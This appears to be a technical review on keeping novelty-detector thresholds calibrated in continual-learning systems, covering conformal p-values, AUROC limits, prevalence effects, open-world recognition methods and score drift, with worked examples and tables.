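# Keeping a novelty detector calibrated while the model it gates keeps changing

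## How a novelty detector gates learning, and how its threshold goes stale

Novelty detection means picking out inputs that differ from the data a system already holds. Statisticians have long studied it as outlier detection, and machine learning researchers usually call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) lists medical diagnosis, fraud and the monitoring of engineering systems among its uses. A novelty detector gives each input a number, the novelty score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

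For a model that never changes, choosing the threshold is nearly a one-time job. An engineer runs the detector on familiar inputs and sets the threshold above most of their scores. Calibration is harder when the system keeps learning after deployment and uses the detector as a gate, training only on flagged inputs, because each round of training changes what counts as familiar while the threshold stays fixed.

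Gates are usually used to reduce cost. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) study arc welding, where checking a weld's quality means cutting it open, so every label destroys a product. They collect new labels and retrain their quality-prediction model only when the detector flags incoming welds as unlike the old ones. Flagging too many welds destroys products unnecessarily, while flagging too few leaves the model predicting the quality of kinds of joints it never trained on.

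### The gating loop

Training on data that arrives in stages, with little or no access to the earlier stages, goes by the name of continual learning. With a novelty detector in front of it, the process runs like this:

1. An input arrives, and the detector scores it against a reference: training data, stored class statistics, a memory bank, or the model's own weights.
2. The detector compares the score with the threshold.
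3. If the score falls below, the system handles the input as usual. If it falls above, the system sets the input aside for learning, sometimes after a person has labelled it.
4. When enough inputs have accumulated, the system trains on them or stores them.
5. The model, the reference or both are now different, and the next input gets its score from the changed version.

None of these steps updates the threshold. That requires a sixth step, and designers differ a good deal on what it should be.

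*Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) describes a loop that resets the novelty threshold each time a network is retrained. The system forecasts generation and consumption for 95 entities on a regional power grid. One network, an autoencoder, compresses the input data and reconstructs it, and a second network makes the forecast. The reconstruction error and the forecast error serve as novelty scores, each with its own threshold. A sample above the threshold goes into a novelty buffer and a sample below it into a familiarity buffer. When a novelty buffer fills, the system retrains the corresponding network, swaps in the new version, sets a new threshold and empties the buffers. The new threshold is a constant α times the updated network's mean error on the samples in both buffers.

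That keeps the threshold on the same scale as the model's current errors, which many systems don't do. But α only adjusts sensitivity and doesn't correspond to a particular false-alarm rate. If the errors on familiar samples follow an exponential distribution, a threshold at twice the mean flags 13.5% of them, but if the errors cluster tightly around the mean, it flags almost none. The network has also just trained on the novelty buffer, so its errors there are probably lower than on fresh samples of the same kind, which makes the threshold too low.

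### What the score measures

Most novelty detectors use one of three families of score. For image classifiers, the score usually comes from the classifier's own confidence. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. One minus the highest probability is a novelty score. Another is the energy, the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is low when at least one class has a large logit. Both scores depend on the size of the logits, which changes as the classifier learns. According to *TOOD* (2026), each addition of classes expands the final layer and permanently changes the scale of its outputs.

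Distance scores use the feature vector that the network computes before it picks a class. The detector measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average or stored example, often adjusting for how widely each class spreads. These distances change when training shifts the features. They can also shrink when a class average or example is added, because the new entry may be closer to the input than the previous nearest one.

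Models that predict sequences supply a third kind. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the average negative log-probability over a passage measures how badly the model predicted it. The same method applies to data other than text. Hahn and colleagues convert current and voltage readings from the welding torch into discrete codes, train a sequence model on them, and use its prediction error as the novelty score. Here the model's weights are the reference, so any training changes every input's score.

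### Setting the threshold

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it passes as familiar, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that some papers treat novel inputs as the positive class and others treat familiar inputs as the positive class. "False positive rate" can therefore mean either the false alarm rate or the miss rate, depending on the paper.

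To fix the false alarm rate, one takes a calibration set, which here means familiar inputs kept out of training, scores them, and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile if 5% is the target. The conformal p-value turns this habit into a guarantee. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, write it with higher scores meaning more novel:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

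where n is the size of the calibration set. (Bates and colleagues use scores that run the other way and count the calibration scores at or below the new one.) The detector flags the input when p is no greater than the chosen rate. With 99 calibration inputs and a rate of 5%, it flags an input whose score ranks among the top five of the hundred. Leaving ties aside, a fresh familiar input is equally likely to land at any of the hundred ranks, so it sets off a false alarm exactly five times in a hundred.

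This argument assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. A calibration set from last year and an input from today may not be, and scores from two versions of a model generally are not.

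Even when the condition holds, the guarantee has limits. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 calibration inputs before it can flag anything. The 5% guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that a practitioner has only one set, and an unlucky one can give invalid results for as long as it stays in use. For a 5% target, the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points for sets of 99 inputs and about 0.7 for sets of 999. These errors don't average out over a run of decisions either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values computed from the same calibration set depend on one another, and a gated learner uses the same set for every admission until someone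 replaces it.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. The miss rate depends on the novel inputs, and nobody has a sample of those in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much it can vary using ODIN, a detector based on classifier confidence, with a model trained on the CIFAR-10 image set. At a single threshold that gave 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4.3% of images from tinyImageNet, 11.4% from LSUN (scenes), and 50.9% from SVHN (photographed house numbers).

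A threshold can also be set without targeting a false alarm rate. Hahn and colleagues divide their validation welds into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong, then choose the threshold that maximises the difference between the two groups' flagging rates. This calibrates the gate to the model's mistakes on familiar welds, which is sensible, but it doesn't show how often the gate will flag a new type of joint.

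### Why a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Most papers on novelty detection lead with a different metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves across the range of scores. The area under it equals the probability that a random novel input scores above a random familiar one, with ties counting as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026).

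AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score or doubling them all leaves AUROC unchanged, but a fixed threshold then falls at a different point in the score distributions.

If a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 on familiar inputs and 3 on novel ones, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and 91% detection. Suppose the model then trains on new material and gets worse at some of the old, which raises the mean score on familiar inputs to 0.5. It also learns something related to the inputs that remain novel, which lowers their mean to 2. The same threshold now gives 12.6% false alarms and 64% detection. The table compares this with two simpler changes that leave the ranking of inputs unchanged.

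| What happened | Familiar mean | Novel mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.645 | 5.0% | 91.2% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.645 | 0.4% | 63.9% | 0.983 |
| All scores double | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1.645 | 20.5% | 98.5% | 0.983 |
| Learning, as above | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.645 | 12.6% | 63.9% | 0.856 |
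| Learning, threshold reset | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.145 | 5.0% | 44.2% | 0.856 |

A paper that reported only AUROC would show no change in the second and third rows, though the gate in the second row now misses more than a third of new inputs and the gate in the third flags a fifth of old ones. Resetting the threshold fully restores the original performance in both cases. The learning case is worse because the score distributions for new and old inputs have moved closer together, which recalibration cannot reverse. Detection is 63.9%, the same as after the uniform fall of 1, but resetting the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% lowers it to 44%.

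Monitoring false alarms alone can't distinguish these situations either. After the uniform fall, the gate would raise very few false alarms, and the only symptom would be that the system learned less than it should.

### The scores, the mix and the meaning of novel

A threshold can fail because the scores change, as described so far, but also because the mix of inputs or the definition of novel changes. One update can cause all three changes at once, and each needs a different repair.

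Novelty scores can shift even when earlier learning is frozen. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, designed an image classifier that adds a small set of weights for each new group of classes and freezes everything it learned earlier. Their novelty score is the log-likelihood of the input under the best-matching group minus its average log-likelihood under all the other groups, so a high score means the input is familiar. Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −10 under its own group and −20 under each of two others, so that it scores 10. Adding a fourth group under which the image has a log-likelihood of −14 raises the average over the others to −18 and lowers the score to 8. The image now scores as less familiar, although neither it nor the features that the frozen network computes for it have changed. Heidari and colleagues conclude that a conformal threshold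 for such a score would need fresh calibration whenever a group is added. Their main novelty study reports ranking measures and does not calibrate a threshold for deployment.

Now hold the scores still, as in the first row of the table, and change the mix. Let π be the novel share, the proportion of incoming inputs that are novel. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

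If 10% of ten thousand inputs are novel, the gate flags 912 of the 1,000 novel inputs and 450 of the 9,000 familiar ones, so about 67% of the flags are right. But as the system learns the novel inputs, they become familiar, and the novel share falls. At a novel share of 1%, the gate flags 91 novel inputs and 495 familiar ones, and only 16% of the flags are right. The false alarm rate is still 5%, the detection rate is still 91%, and a conformal guarantee would still hold. Getting back to two-thirds of the flags being right would require raising the threshold to about 2.75, which would reduce detection to 60%. If the learning shift and the fall in novel share happened together and the threshold stayed the same, only about 5% of the flags would be right.

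Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on a detector that scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and treats them as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it over three lists of dates and checked every flag against the official release calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, all 126 flags were right. On first Fridays, 82% of which had a jobs report, 91% of the flags were right. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, where about one date in ten had an inflation release, only 109 of 596 flags were right, or 18%, close to the 17.7% that the precision formula predicted.

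That match deserves some caution, because Huang and colleagues fed the formula each list's own detection rate. Their counts imply that this rate fell from 90% on the Federal Reserve dates to about 66% on the inflation dates, although their account treats it as something that should carry over between lists. No one could have corrected for the drop without the official calendars. They are still right that false alarms can't be identified from inside the set of accepted items, and the training data that a gate admits is such a set. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, since it stays the same whatever the share of novel items, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes.

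Learning is supposed to change which inputs count as novel. After each stage of its evaluation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) counts the classes learned so far as familiar and all later ones as novel, so an input can go from novel to familiar without changing. In the earlier example with a novel share of 10%, half the novel inputs might belong to a single class that the system now learns. If the update left every score unchanged, the gate would still flag 91% of that class, and those flags would now be false alarms. The overall false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, and precision would fall from 67% to about 33%. Real training lowers the scores of the class it covers, so the rise is usually smaller, by an amount that depends on how well the class was learned.

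What counts as novel is also partly a matter of choice. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, from semantic shift, where that relation changes, as it does when new classes appear. For a model trained on dogs, a dog in a raincoat is covariate shift and a fox is semantic shift. Whether the dog in a raincoat should trigger learning depends on what the system is for. Whoever assembles the calibration set makes this choice by including or excluding such dogs, and if the choice later changes, the old threshold becomes wrong even if nothing else has changed.

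### Calibration inputs that the model has trained on

When the scores have moved, the natural fix is to rescore the calibration set with the new model. *Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (2026) does this during training, recomputing the score of each calibration input and resetting the cut-off after every parameter update. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) instead calls for a new calibration run on fresh data when an agent has changed since calibration. Using fresh data matters a great deal if any of the old calibration inputs have been used in training.

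The conformal p-value works because nothing distinguishes a new familiar input from the calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. Training on the calibration inputs makes them different from new ones, because training fits the model to the data it sees, and a model that fits an input well usually gives it a low novelty score. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the intuition that the calibration scores carry information about how the model will do on future data because training made no use of the calibration sample.

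If training lowers the scores of the calibration inputs by half a standard deviation relative to fresh familiar inputs, the 95th percentile of the calibration scores is 1.145 rather than 1.645, and 12.6% of fresh familiar inputs exceed it. An engineer who checks this threshold against the calibration set will still measure a false alarm rate of exactly 5%.

Such gaps occur in practice. Heidari and colleagues fitted mixtures of Gaussians to image features as an alternative description of each group of classes. The log-likelihood was roughly 70 nats (natural-log units) higher on the training images than on held-out images, which they read as a sign of overfitting. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a threshold set on training data for 10% false alarms produced 19.4%, while one set on held-out familiar data produced 10.0%.

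The p-value stays valid even if the scoring model trains on the calibration inputs, as long as the new inputs take part in training on the same terms. Lee and colleagues use this to avoid setting aside part of a small reference set for calibration. They fit the scoring model to the reference and test data together, with a training procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the points being compared. A gated learner can rarely do the same, because it trained on earlier inputs before the new ones arrived, and treating them equally would mean refitting the scorer for each new batch.

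The remaining option is to hold data back for calibration, which is awkward in a system meant to learn from scarce new examples. The model can't train on any new-class example that goes into the calibration set, but without such examples the set covers only what was familiar before the class arrived. Ordinary traffic is plentiful and mostly familiar, but if the engineer calibrates on inputs that the gate passed as familiar, none of them will have scored above the old threshold when they came in, so the detector's past decisions begin to influence its future ones.

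## Open-world recognition: setting the threshold once or after every new class

An ordinary image classifier assigns every photograph to one of the classes it trained on, even if the photograph shows something it has never seen. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) formally defined the gating loop for a system that can instead label a photograph "unknown", send it to people to be classified, and add the new classes without retraining from scratch. The definition also requires each class's recognition function to limit "open space risk", the share of the region it accepts that lies far from any training example.

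### The nearest non-outlier rule

Their own method, nearest non-outlier (NNO), represents each class by the average of its feature vectors. A matrix W, learned from data, reshapes the feature space so that images land closer to the average of their own class than to the others. NNO then scores an image x for class i as

score = Z × (1 − distance from Wx to Wμ / τ)

where μ is the average of class i and Z is a positive constant. The score is positive if the image lies within τ of the average. If no class gives a positive score, NNO calls the image unknown. The novelty score is therefore the distance to the nearest class average, and τ is its threshold, the same for every class.

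Bendale and Boult learned W on an initial group of 50 or 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set τ on the same classes by treating some as unknown, picking the value with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and averaging over several such splits. After that, W and τ never changed. To learn a new class, NNO only computes the class's average and adds it to the list.

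With everything else frozen, adding a new average can only shorten an image's distance to the nearest one. False alarms on old classes therefore can't rise, and misses on classes that are still unknown can't fall. Suppose each class's region contains 0.1% of unknown images, independently of the other regions. The miss rate is then 4.9% with 50 classes and 39% with 500. Real regions overlap, so the true rise would be slower. Images of the newly added classes are a separate concern, since W was never trained to gather them around their averages.

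In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Bendale and Boult report that NNO did almost 74% better than a nearest-average classifier that can't answer "unknown". That classifier gets every unknown image wrong, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether τ was in the right place. In a smaller test with 50 initial classes, moving τ by 20% from its value of about 5,000 made little difference. They never re-estimated τ after adding classes, so their results can't show how much freezing it hurt performance.

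### Updating everything after each labelled image

De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo (2016), in *Online Open World Recognition*, objected that freezing the metric and the threshold contradicts the premise of an open world, in which the problem reveals itself gradually and the best settings probably change. Their online version of NNO turns distance into a confidence, exp(−d / 2θ), where d is the squared distance to a class average under the current W and θ is a bandwidth that controls how fast confidence falls. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more familiar. For each image in the stream, the system does the following:

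1. It finds the class with the highest confidence and answers "unknown" if that confidence is no higher than τ. It then receives the true label.
2. It moves the average of the true class towards the image, by a step that shrinks as the class accumulates examples.
3. It changes W by one gradient step to make the correct class more probable.
4. It adds up the image's distances to all the class averages and folds the sum into θ, which is a running average.
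5. It folds the image's confidence for its true class into τ, which is the average of such confidences since the last new class arrived. If the image belongs to a new class, τ goes back to zero.

In step 5, the system computes the confidence before the model learns from that image, which avoids calibrating on inputs the model has trained on. An outside source labels every image, accepted or flagged, so the detector isn't evaluated against its own decisions. Few deployed gates would have labels for every input.

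A threshold at the average confidence of familiar images flags roughly half of them as novel if confidences are spread evenly around the average. The true figure is somewhat lower because the gate uses the highest confidence over all classes, but the rule is not designed to meet a chosen false alarm rate. Resetting τ to zero also switches the gate off, since confidence is always positive, and the next labelled image alone then sets the threshold.

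The bandwidth θ causes a subtler problem because the published formula scales it with the sum of the distances, not their mean, so it grows with the number of classes. For a familiar image at half the average distance and an unknown one at 0.8 times the average, the confidences are 0.951 and 0.923 with 5 classes, but 0.9975 and 0.9960 with 100. The familiar image still has the higher confidence, but a small error in τ is now enough to put both images on the same side of it.

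De Rosa and colleagues also built a variant that covers the feature space with many small balls. An image outside the nearest ball starts a new one, a correct prediction moves the ball's centre, and each mistake shrinks its radius. Confidence is the share of the ball's examples that belong to the class, multiplied by a function that decreases with distance and whose bandwidth depends on the ball's radius. The threshold is again a running average, plus a margin (a Hoeffding bound) to allow for having seen few examples. With 50 classes, the margin is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 10,000. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.21 causes many more images to be flagged. The bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful when the model producing the confidences keeps changing.

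### What the online experiments tested

The first experiment added ImageNet classes in batches of ten and measured ordinary accuracy. At 1,000 classes, a nearest-average classifier scored 6% with W frozen after the first 20 classes, 19% when updated online, and 14% when retrained on all the classes at once. This is good evidence for updating the metric, but the experiment had no unknown classes, so it provides no evidence about the threshold.

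In the second experiment, De Rosa and colleagues followed Bendale and Boult's protocol, starting with 50 classes and adding 50 at a time. The online methods beat the frozen ones whether or not the test included unknown classes. But online NNO differed from the original in its metric, confidence function and threshold.

The third experiment was closer to deployment. Its stream had 200 classes with 1,200 images each, divided into 40 segments. Half of the classes were to be learned and half were to remain unknown. Each of the first 20 segments introduced five classes of each kind, and every class disappeared 20 segments after it arrived. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and the detection rate on unknown ones, so a gate that did well on only one of them scored low. The online systems beat versions whose W stopped learning after five segments. As in the earlier experiments,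 the systems differed in their metric, and no experiment compared a moving threshold with a fixed one on the same metric.

The stream experiment measured average confidence and found that it changed over time, which supports the objection to a fixed τ. For online NNO, however, the averages on known and unknown images were almost identical, and De Rosa and colleagues concluded that finding a good threshold was almost impossible. The bandwidth formula may be part of the reason. Nearly equal averages don't prove that the two groups overlap, because confidences that are all close to 1 can still be higher for known images than for unknown ones. The ball variant kept the two averages well apart.

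### Held-out images in later deep versions

Robotics researchers kept the nearest-average rule but replaced the fixed features with a neural network. That makes the threshold harder to maintain because training moves the features of every old class, a general problem for deep classifiers that learn in sequence. In *Knowledge is Never Enough*, Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2019) again used a running threshold. They updated it using the score each training image received for its true class, and gave three times as much weight to images the gate would have rejected, which pulls the threshold towards accepting more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their system beat frozen NNO by 9 percentage points on average with 50 unknown classes in the test. It rarely rejected known classes.

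The threshold came from images the network had just trained on. *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (Fontanel, Cermelli et al., 2020) later showed the drawback by comparing four ways of setting the threshold on the same feature extractor, using photographs of household objects. The false alarm rates below cover only known objects that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly.

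| Threshold | Images used to set it | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, one for all classes | Training images | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| Learned, one per class | Training images | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| Learned, one for all classes | Held-out images | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| Learned, one per class | Held-out images | 27.4% | 65.2% |

Switching from training images to held-out images reduced false alarms far more than changing the rule did. Fontanel and colleagues explain that a network is overconfident on its training images, so it treats a mug it hasn't seen as unknown even when it has learned the class. CIFAR-100 has no such change of physical objects between training and test, which may be why the running threshold looked harmless there. Even in the best row, the detector flags more than a quarter of familiar objects as unknown. The held-out images were a fifth of a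 2,000-image memory, or about 15 per class if the 26 known classes shared it evenly, which is very few for locating the edge of a class.

### Treating known classes as unknown

An engineer can estimate false alarms from held-out images of known classes. To estimate misses, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in the workshop paper *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, proposed leaving out whole classes. They started from an existing system, SHELS, which computes an image's similarity to each class and calls the image unknown if every similarity is more than one standard deviation below that class's average. They kept this rule but searched for the number of standard deviations, η, instead of fixing it at one. A larger η means fewer flags.

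Before deployment, they remove one known class, train a network on the rest, and find the η that best separates the removed class from the others. They repeat this for every class and average the resulting values of η. When a real new class turns up, the system requests a labelled training set for it. Before learning the class, the system works out which η would have been best, then averages that value with the old η to get the next one. After the network learns the class, the system recomputes the averages and standard deviations of all the old classes, which requires storing all the earlier training data.

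They compare it with a search they call "cheating", which picks η using examples of the class about to arrive. They ran both on three datasets of small images with ten classes each, starting from five random classes and adding the others one at a time, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on known classes and the detection rate on the new class.

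| Images | Known classes | η from the method | η from cheating | Accuracy, η = 1 | Accuracy, method | Accuracy, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 91.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | 9 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 41.3% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 72.6% | 72.3% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 17.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 54.9% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
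| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 7.7% | 25.0% | 20.7% |

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez conclude that their method closely matches cheating. The accuracies mostly support this, but only the five-class rows test the idea of leaving out known classes. Each real new class halves the weight of the original estimate, so by nine classes that estimate has a weight of one sixteenth and the real, labelled new classes supply the rest. At five classes, the method's values of η agree with the cheating values almost exactly on digits, roughly on clothing and poorly on photographs.

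The averaging also makes η lag behind its best value. As classes were added on MNIST, the best η in hindsight fell from 1.55 to 1.17, 0.59 and 0.40, while the method used 1.56, 1.56, 1.36 and 0.98. With seven known classes, the method detected 39% of the new class. Cheating by using the hindsight η detected 66%, but was less accurate on the known classes. After correction for multiple tests, the method's gain over η = 1 on MNIST was significant only at nine classes.

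A gate that flagged everything would score 50% on this measure, and every nine-class result on clothing and photographs is below that. With nine classes, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled only about 5% of familiar test images under the method's threshold and 12% under the original one. No choice of η can fix a classifier that inaccurate. Cheating isn't a true upper bound, since it measures the known classes on training images, and on CIFAR-10 with five classes it did slightly worse than leaving η at 1.

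### When known classes are a fair stand-in

Leaving classes out gives a fair threshold if the classes are exchangeable, meaning that the next unknown class relates to the known ones as they relate to each other. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez arranged this by drawing their starting classes at random. Even then, five classes are a small sample, and each trial network learned four classes while the deployed network learned five.

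The classes that arrive in deployment are not sampled the way the left-out classes were. Engineers tend to start with common, distinct categories, so later ones may be rarer or more similar to existing ones. Suppose familiar images have novelty scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the left-out classes have mean 3 with the same spread. A threshold of 1.5 balances the two errors, flagging 6.7% of familiar images and missing 6.7% of novel ones. If the real new classes have mean 2, the gate misses 31% of their images. If they have mean 5, it misses almost none but still flags 6.7% of familiar images, when a threshold of 2.5 would have held both errors to 0.6%.

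The stand-ins must also be unknown to the model. Bendale and Boult's pseudocode learns W from all the initial classes before splitting them into known and unknown, so the pretend unknowns help shape the metric later used to detect them. They probably lie further from the other classes than real unknowns would, which makes τ too loose. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez avoid this by leaving out one class at a time and retraining, which takes one training run per class.

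The practice of setting a threshold by treating some known classes as unknown remained in use after NNO's frozen threshold. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommends it for setting the cut-off of its classifier, which models the edges of each class statistically. Other papers used different stand-ins for unknown images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) used familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The resulting threshold flagged more images than the best threshold did in every test, but a bias with a known direction is easier to tolerate. *C2AE* (2019) trained a network to reconstruct an image given a class label and used the errors under wrong labels. Its best threshold depends on the expected share of unknown images, which changes as a gated learner learns new classes.

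*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, by Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, criticised the common practice of tuning the threshold on the test set. It proposed fixing the threshold beforehand using a surrogate set of unknown images, then scoring the system at that threshold. *COSTARR* (2025) used this score as its main measure. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which deals with fine-grained categories, did not, because the surrogate often comes from a different dataset. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) had raised the same concern about outliers used in training.

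*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, provides some evidence on the other side. It tuned the detector's temperature and input perturbation on one set of outliers and tested on others, and the choice of tuning set made little difference to the miss rate. The threshold is a separate choice, though. Benchmarks often set a new threshold for each outlier dataset, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, whereas a deployed detector needs a single one that isn't tailored to any of them.

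*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) uses no stand-in and sets each class's threshold at a fixed quantile of that class's own scores. This controls false alarms if the scores come from images outside the training set, but it doesn't measure the miss rate.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses classes seen exactly once to stand in for classes not yet seen, an approach based on the Good-Turing estimator and backed by a proof. If 30 of 1,000 labelled images are the only examples of their class, the p-value for the next image belonging to a new class is 31/1,001, or about 3%. This p-value doesn't depend on what the image looks like, so it can show that new classes have become rare but can't identify which images belong to them. The method also requires the labelled images and the next one to be exchangeable, which fails when the gate sends only flagged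 images for labelling.

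## Image classifiers that learn classes in sequence: how scores drift and how they are corrected

NNO kept its features frozen while it added classes. A deep network that trains on each new group of classes changes its features and output layer, so its novelty score for the same photograph can change over time. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects novelty detectors. In its experiments, the network receives labelled classes on a fixed schedule, whatever the detector flags. This setup is unrealistic because the detector gates nothing, but it ensures that any change in the scores comes from learning and not from the detector's earlier decisions.

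### Known, forgotten and not yet seen

Their harder test uses TinyImageNet, 200 classes of small photographs, which the network learns in ten stages of 20 randomly chosen classes. After each stage, they sort the test images into three sets:

- Known images belong to any class learned so far, and the network labels them correctly.
- Forgotten images belong to a class from an earlier stage. The network labelled them correctly just after that stage and gets them wrong now.
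- Unseen images belong to classes that the network will only learn later.

Of the four detectors tested, the simplest, which scores an image by its highest softmax probability, generally worked best. Its AUROC still fell over successive stages, even though the known set contains only images that the network classifies correctly. At the last stage tested, a network that simply trained on each new group had an AUROC of 64% on images from earlier stages. Two methods of limiting forgetting did better on these images. MAS, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 75%, and LwF, which trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, reached 77%. On images from the newest stage, the unprotected network did best, with 80% against 74% for MAS and 77% for LwF, because protecting the old classes made the new ones harder to learn and so harder to tell from unseen ones.

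Distance scores did worse. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from class averages and adjusts for the spread of the features. It kept the averages computed at earlier stages while the features moved away from them. With one replay method, its performance was close to random.

The forgotten images are the most interesting for a gate. Aljundi and colleagues measured how well the softmax score separates them from each of the other sets, using the average of the two error rates at the best threshold. Guessing gives 50%.

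| How the network learned TinyImageNet | Stage | Error, forgotten vs known | Error, forgotten vs unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on each stage | 2 | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain training on each stage | 9 | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| MAS | 2 | 15.4% | 49.7% |
| MAS | 9 | 18.9% | 48.6% |
| Replay of 25 stored images per class | 2 | 21.3% | 46.3% |
| Replay of 25 stored images per class | 9 | 30.6% | 46.5% |

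The detector can barely distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones. The exception was a sequence of eight datasets, running from flowers to house numbers, in which the softmax score often separated the two. The unseen images there came from a different dataset, which made them easier to distinguish than photographs of the same kind showing a new class.

Flagging a forgotten image is a false alarm if "familiar" means "belongs to a class on the list", but useful if the gate is meant to find what the network needs to learn. Aljundi and colleagues suggest treating forgotten images as a separate group for relearning. The choice greatly affects the threshold. With 25 replayed images per class, final accuracy was 26%, so about three-quarters of the test images from learned classes were not in the known set. A threshold that flagged 5% of the known images and half of the rest would have a false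 alarm rate of 38% across all test images from those classes.

### An outlier set that expires

The TinyImageNet sequence has 180 unseen classes after the first stage, 20 after the ninth and none after the tenth, so Aljundi and colleagues stop testing detection at stage nine. An engineer who keeps a set of novel images to check the miss rate has the same problem, because the model learns classes at one stage that were held out as novel at the stage before.

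Suppose that after stage four, the gate flags 90% of images from the 120 classes the network hasn't seen. Stage five teaches the network 20 of those classes well enough that the gate now flags only 10% of their images, while it still flags 90% of images from the other 100. If the checking set still labels the 20 learned classes as unseen, measured detection drops to 77%. An engineer who tightens the gate to get back to 90% will increase false alarms unnecessarily.

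Removing classes from the set of novel examples as the network learns them works until the set runs out. Permanently reserving some classes means the network never learns them. Holding out known classes, as in open-world recognition, renews the supply but requires extra training. The remaining option is to borrow novel images from a dataset the network will never learn. Aljundi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 this way to tune their detectors' settings.

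*TOOD*, by ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, takes all its outliers from outside datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Its networks learn CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes or CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten, and they are tested against the same outside datasets at every stage, so measurements from different stages are comparable. The test is less realistic for a gate, though, because the next class to arrive usually resembles the old classes more than these outliers do.

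### Detection can fade while accuracy holds

With the outliers fixed, ElAraby and colleagues can define OOD forgetting for each task as the AUROC on that task's images just after the network learns that task, minus the AUROC on the same task's images at the end of the sequence. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.70, OOD forgetting is 0.20. Averaging over tasks gives one number for each learning method.

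They compared this with ordinary forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks. They also measured feature drift, the rearrangement of old images' features during training, using centred kernel alignment, which compares how two versions of a network arrange the same images. Across learning methods on CIFAR-10, drift correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.88) but weakly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, p = 0.27), though one would expect it to explain both.

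The predicted label depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score depends on how large that logit is. If an image from an earlier class has logits of 18 for its own class and 10 for the runner-up, and later training shrinks them to 6 and 2, the label is still right but the energy score has fallen by about two-thirds.

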